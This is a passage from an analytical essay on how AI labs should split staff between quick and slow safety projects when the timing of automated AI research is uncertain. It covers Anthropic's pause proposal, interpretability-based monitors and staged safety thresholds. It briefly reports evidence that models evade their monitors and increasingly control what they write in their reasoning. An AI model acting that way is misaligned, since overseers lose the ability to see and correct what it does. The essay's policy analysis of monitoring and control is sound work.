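Suppose the right probability is 10%, but people impressed by their coding agents put it at 50%. The lab then assigns 75 people to quick projects, which raises its expected loss by 30, from 22.5 to 52.5. If the right probability is 50% and the lab believes 10%, its expected loss rises by 50, from 37.5 to 87.5. Underestimating automation is the worse mistake in this example, but overestimating it still more than doubles the expected loss.

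The difference arises entirely because one kind of unpreparedness is worse than the other. If both were equally bad, at 100, the best share for quick projects would equal p, and either error would cause a loss of 16. An even split does fairly well if the lab doesn't know which probability to believe. Its loss is 7.5 more than the best choice's in one case and 12.5 more in the other.

Real projects do not divide so neatly. Good monitoring is useful whenever automation arrives, and a slow project may produce something valuable in its second year, so a wrong forecast would do less harm. Early automation might also let AI finish the slow projects quickly, which would reduce the harm further, but only if the lab could trust the results.

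### The pause option and the interpretability team

Anthropic's best-known policy proposal from 2026 is meant for a world where automation comes early. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI reliably follow human intentions and values) can keep up. The company said it expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

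A coordinated pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems for other technologies, such as the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but this took decades. Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab would achieve much less, since it would change which lab was ahead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

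Anthropic connects this proposal to automated coding by presenting its code counts and research tests as evidence that AI development is speeding up. But its stated reason for wanting the option to pause is that institutions and alignment research may not keep up, which could be true even if the code counts greatly overstate the speedup. Having the option also does little harm if nobody uses it. If automation is 15 years away, a verification system that takes ten years to build will be ready in time if work starts now, but not if work starts only once the danger is obvious.

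An exaggerated estimate could do more harm once a pause is an option. Anthropic says a credible pause needs agreed terms for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. If the trigger were each lab's own estimate of its speedup, a lab that overestimated could stop too soon, and a lab that wanted to continue could find reasons to report a low figure. Outside measurement would matter much more for a pause than it does for a company's voluntary policy.

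Pachocki also publicly supports slowing down, mainly because of concerns about monitoring. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the labs' frameworks. Evidence that models can evade their monitors supports this position regardless of how fast OpenAI's researchers are working.

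The clearest recent move towards quick projects came from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team is shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Such tools are already becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

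Those reasons come from the results of interpretability research, not from anyone's experience with coding agents. They would support much the same change if automated research were ten years away, because it makes sense to put more people on a method that works. The deadline is harder to justify by those reasons alone, since a team that was sure it had ten years would have less need for one. But even if the deadline reflects a belief in short timelines, that belief may not come from coding experience. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects automated researchers in 2027 based on quite different evidence.

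The change could still do harm if the new tools stay too unreliable to depend on and automation comes late, because Anthropic will have slowed down work on a full explanation that might have provided something better. If automation comes early, a full explanation would probably not have been ready anyway. Monitors that read a model's internal activity would then be especially valuable, because models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

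### Whether to act on short timelines that may be wrong

In the hypothetical budget, a lab that thinks early automation has only a 10% chance should still assign a quarter of its staff to prepare for it. The argument for acting on short timelines, even if they are probably wrong, is that being caught unprepared is worse than preparing too soon, so the lab should do more than the probability alone would suggest. Anthropic reasons similarly, saying it worries more about faster futures because they would leave far less room for preparation. On this view, whether lab staff are biased matters less, because even a heavily corrected estimate leaves a chance worth preparing for.

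However, the argument depends on the assumed harm from being unprepared, which is even harder to estimate than the date of automation. If being unprepared for early automation is 30 times as bad as being unprepared for late automation, rather than three times, the lab should put 77 of its 100 researchers on quick projects when the probability of early automation is 10%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, a probability of 1% is enough to justify 91. The lab would then do almost the same thing regardless of the evidence about timing. People who already fear early automation are also likely to assume the most harm from being unprepared for it, so the same bias can affect their estimates of both probability and harm.

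Repeated short deadlines also lead a lab to neglect slow projects. Suppose a lab gives automation a 10% chance of arriving in each 18-month period, and always concentrates on work that will pay off within the current one. The chance that seven such periods pass without automation is 48%. In that case the lab would have gone more than ten years without finishing any five-year project, even though its estimate was always correct. If the chance in each period were 50%, seven periods would pass without automation less than 1% of the time, and neglecting slow work would hardly matter. So the lower the true probability, the more important it is to keep some people on slow projects.

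Caution also doesn't always lead to the same action. Someone who expects automated research next year might support a pause, or might want to train the next model quickly so that a careful lab gets there first. Anthropic's policy warns that a lab that pauses alone could lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The claim that it is safer to assume short timelines is therefore of little use until someone specifies what the lab would do differently.

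The argument works best for measures that are useful in either case and easy to reverse. A lab would lose relatively little by adopting central logs, outside reviews and better surveys if automation turns out to be far away. The argument is weaker for closing down long-term research or giving AI control of safety work, because a lab could not easily undo those decisions if its estimate proved wrong. Strict security falls in between. Google says that its highest level may be worth having for automated research even if it substantially hinders innovation, but prefers a lower level for models that only accelerate research.

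Labs could also make their safety plans less sensitive to any single estimate. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, each with a less demanding version of the safeguards. If the only threshold is a doubling, a whole set of safeguards can apply at an estimate of 2 but not at 1.7. If some safeguards took effect at 1.3 and others at 1.6, an error of the same size would bring forward or delay only a few.
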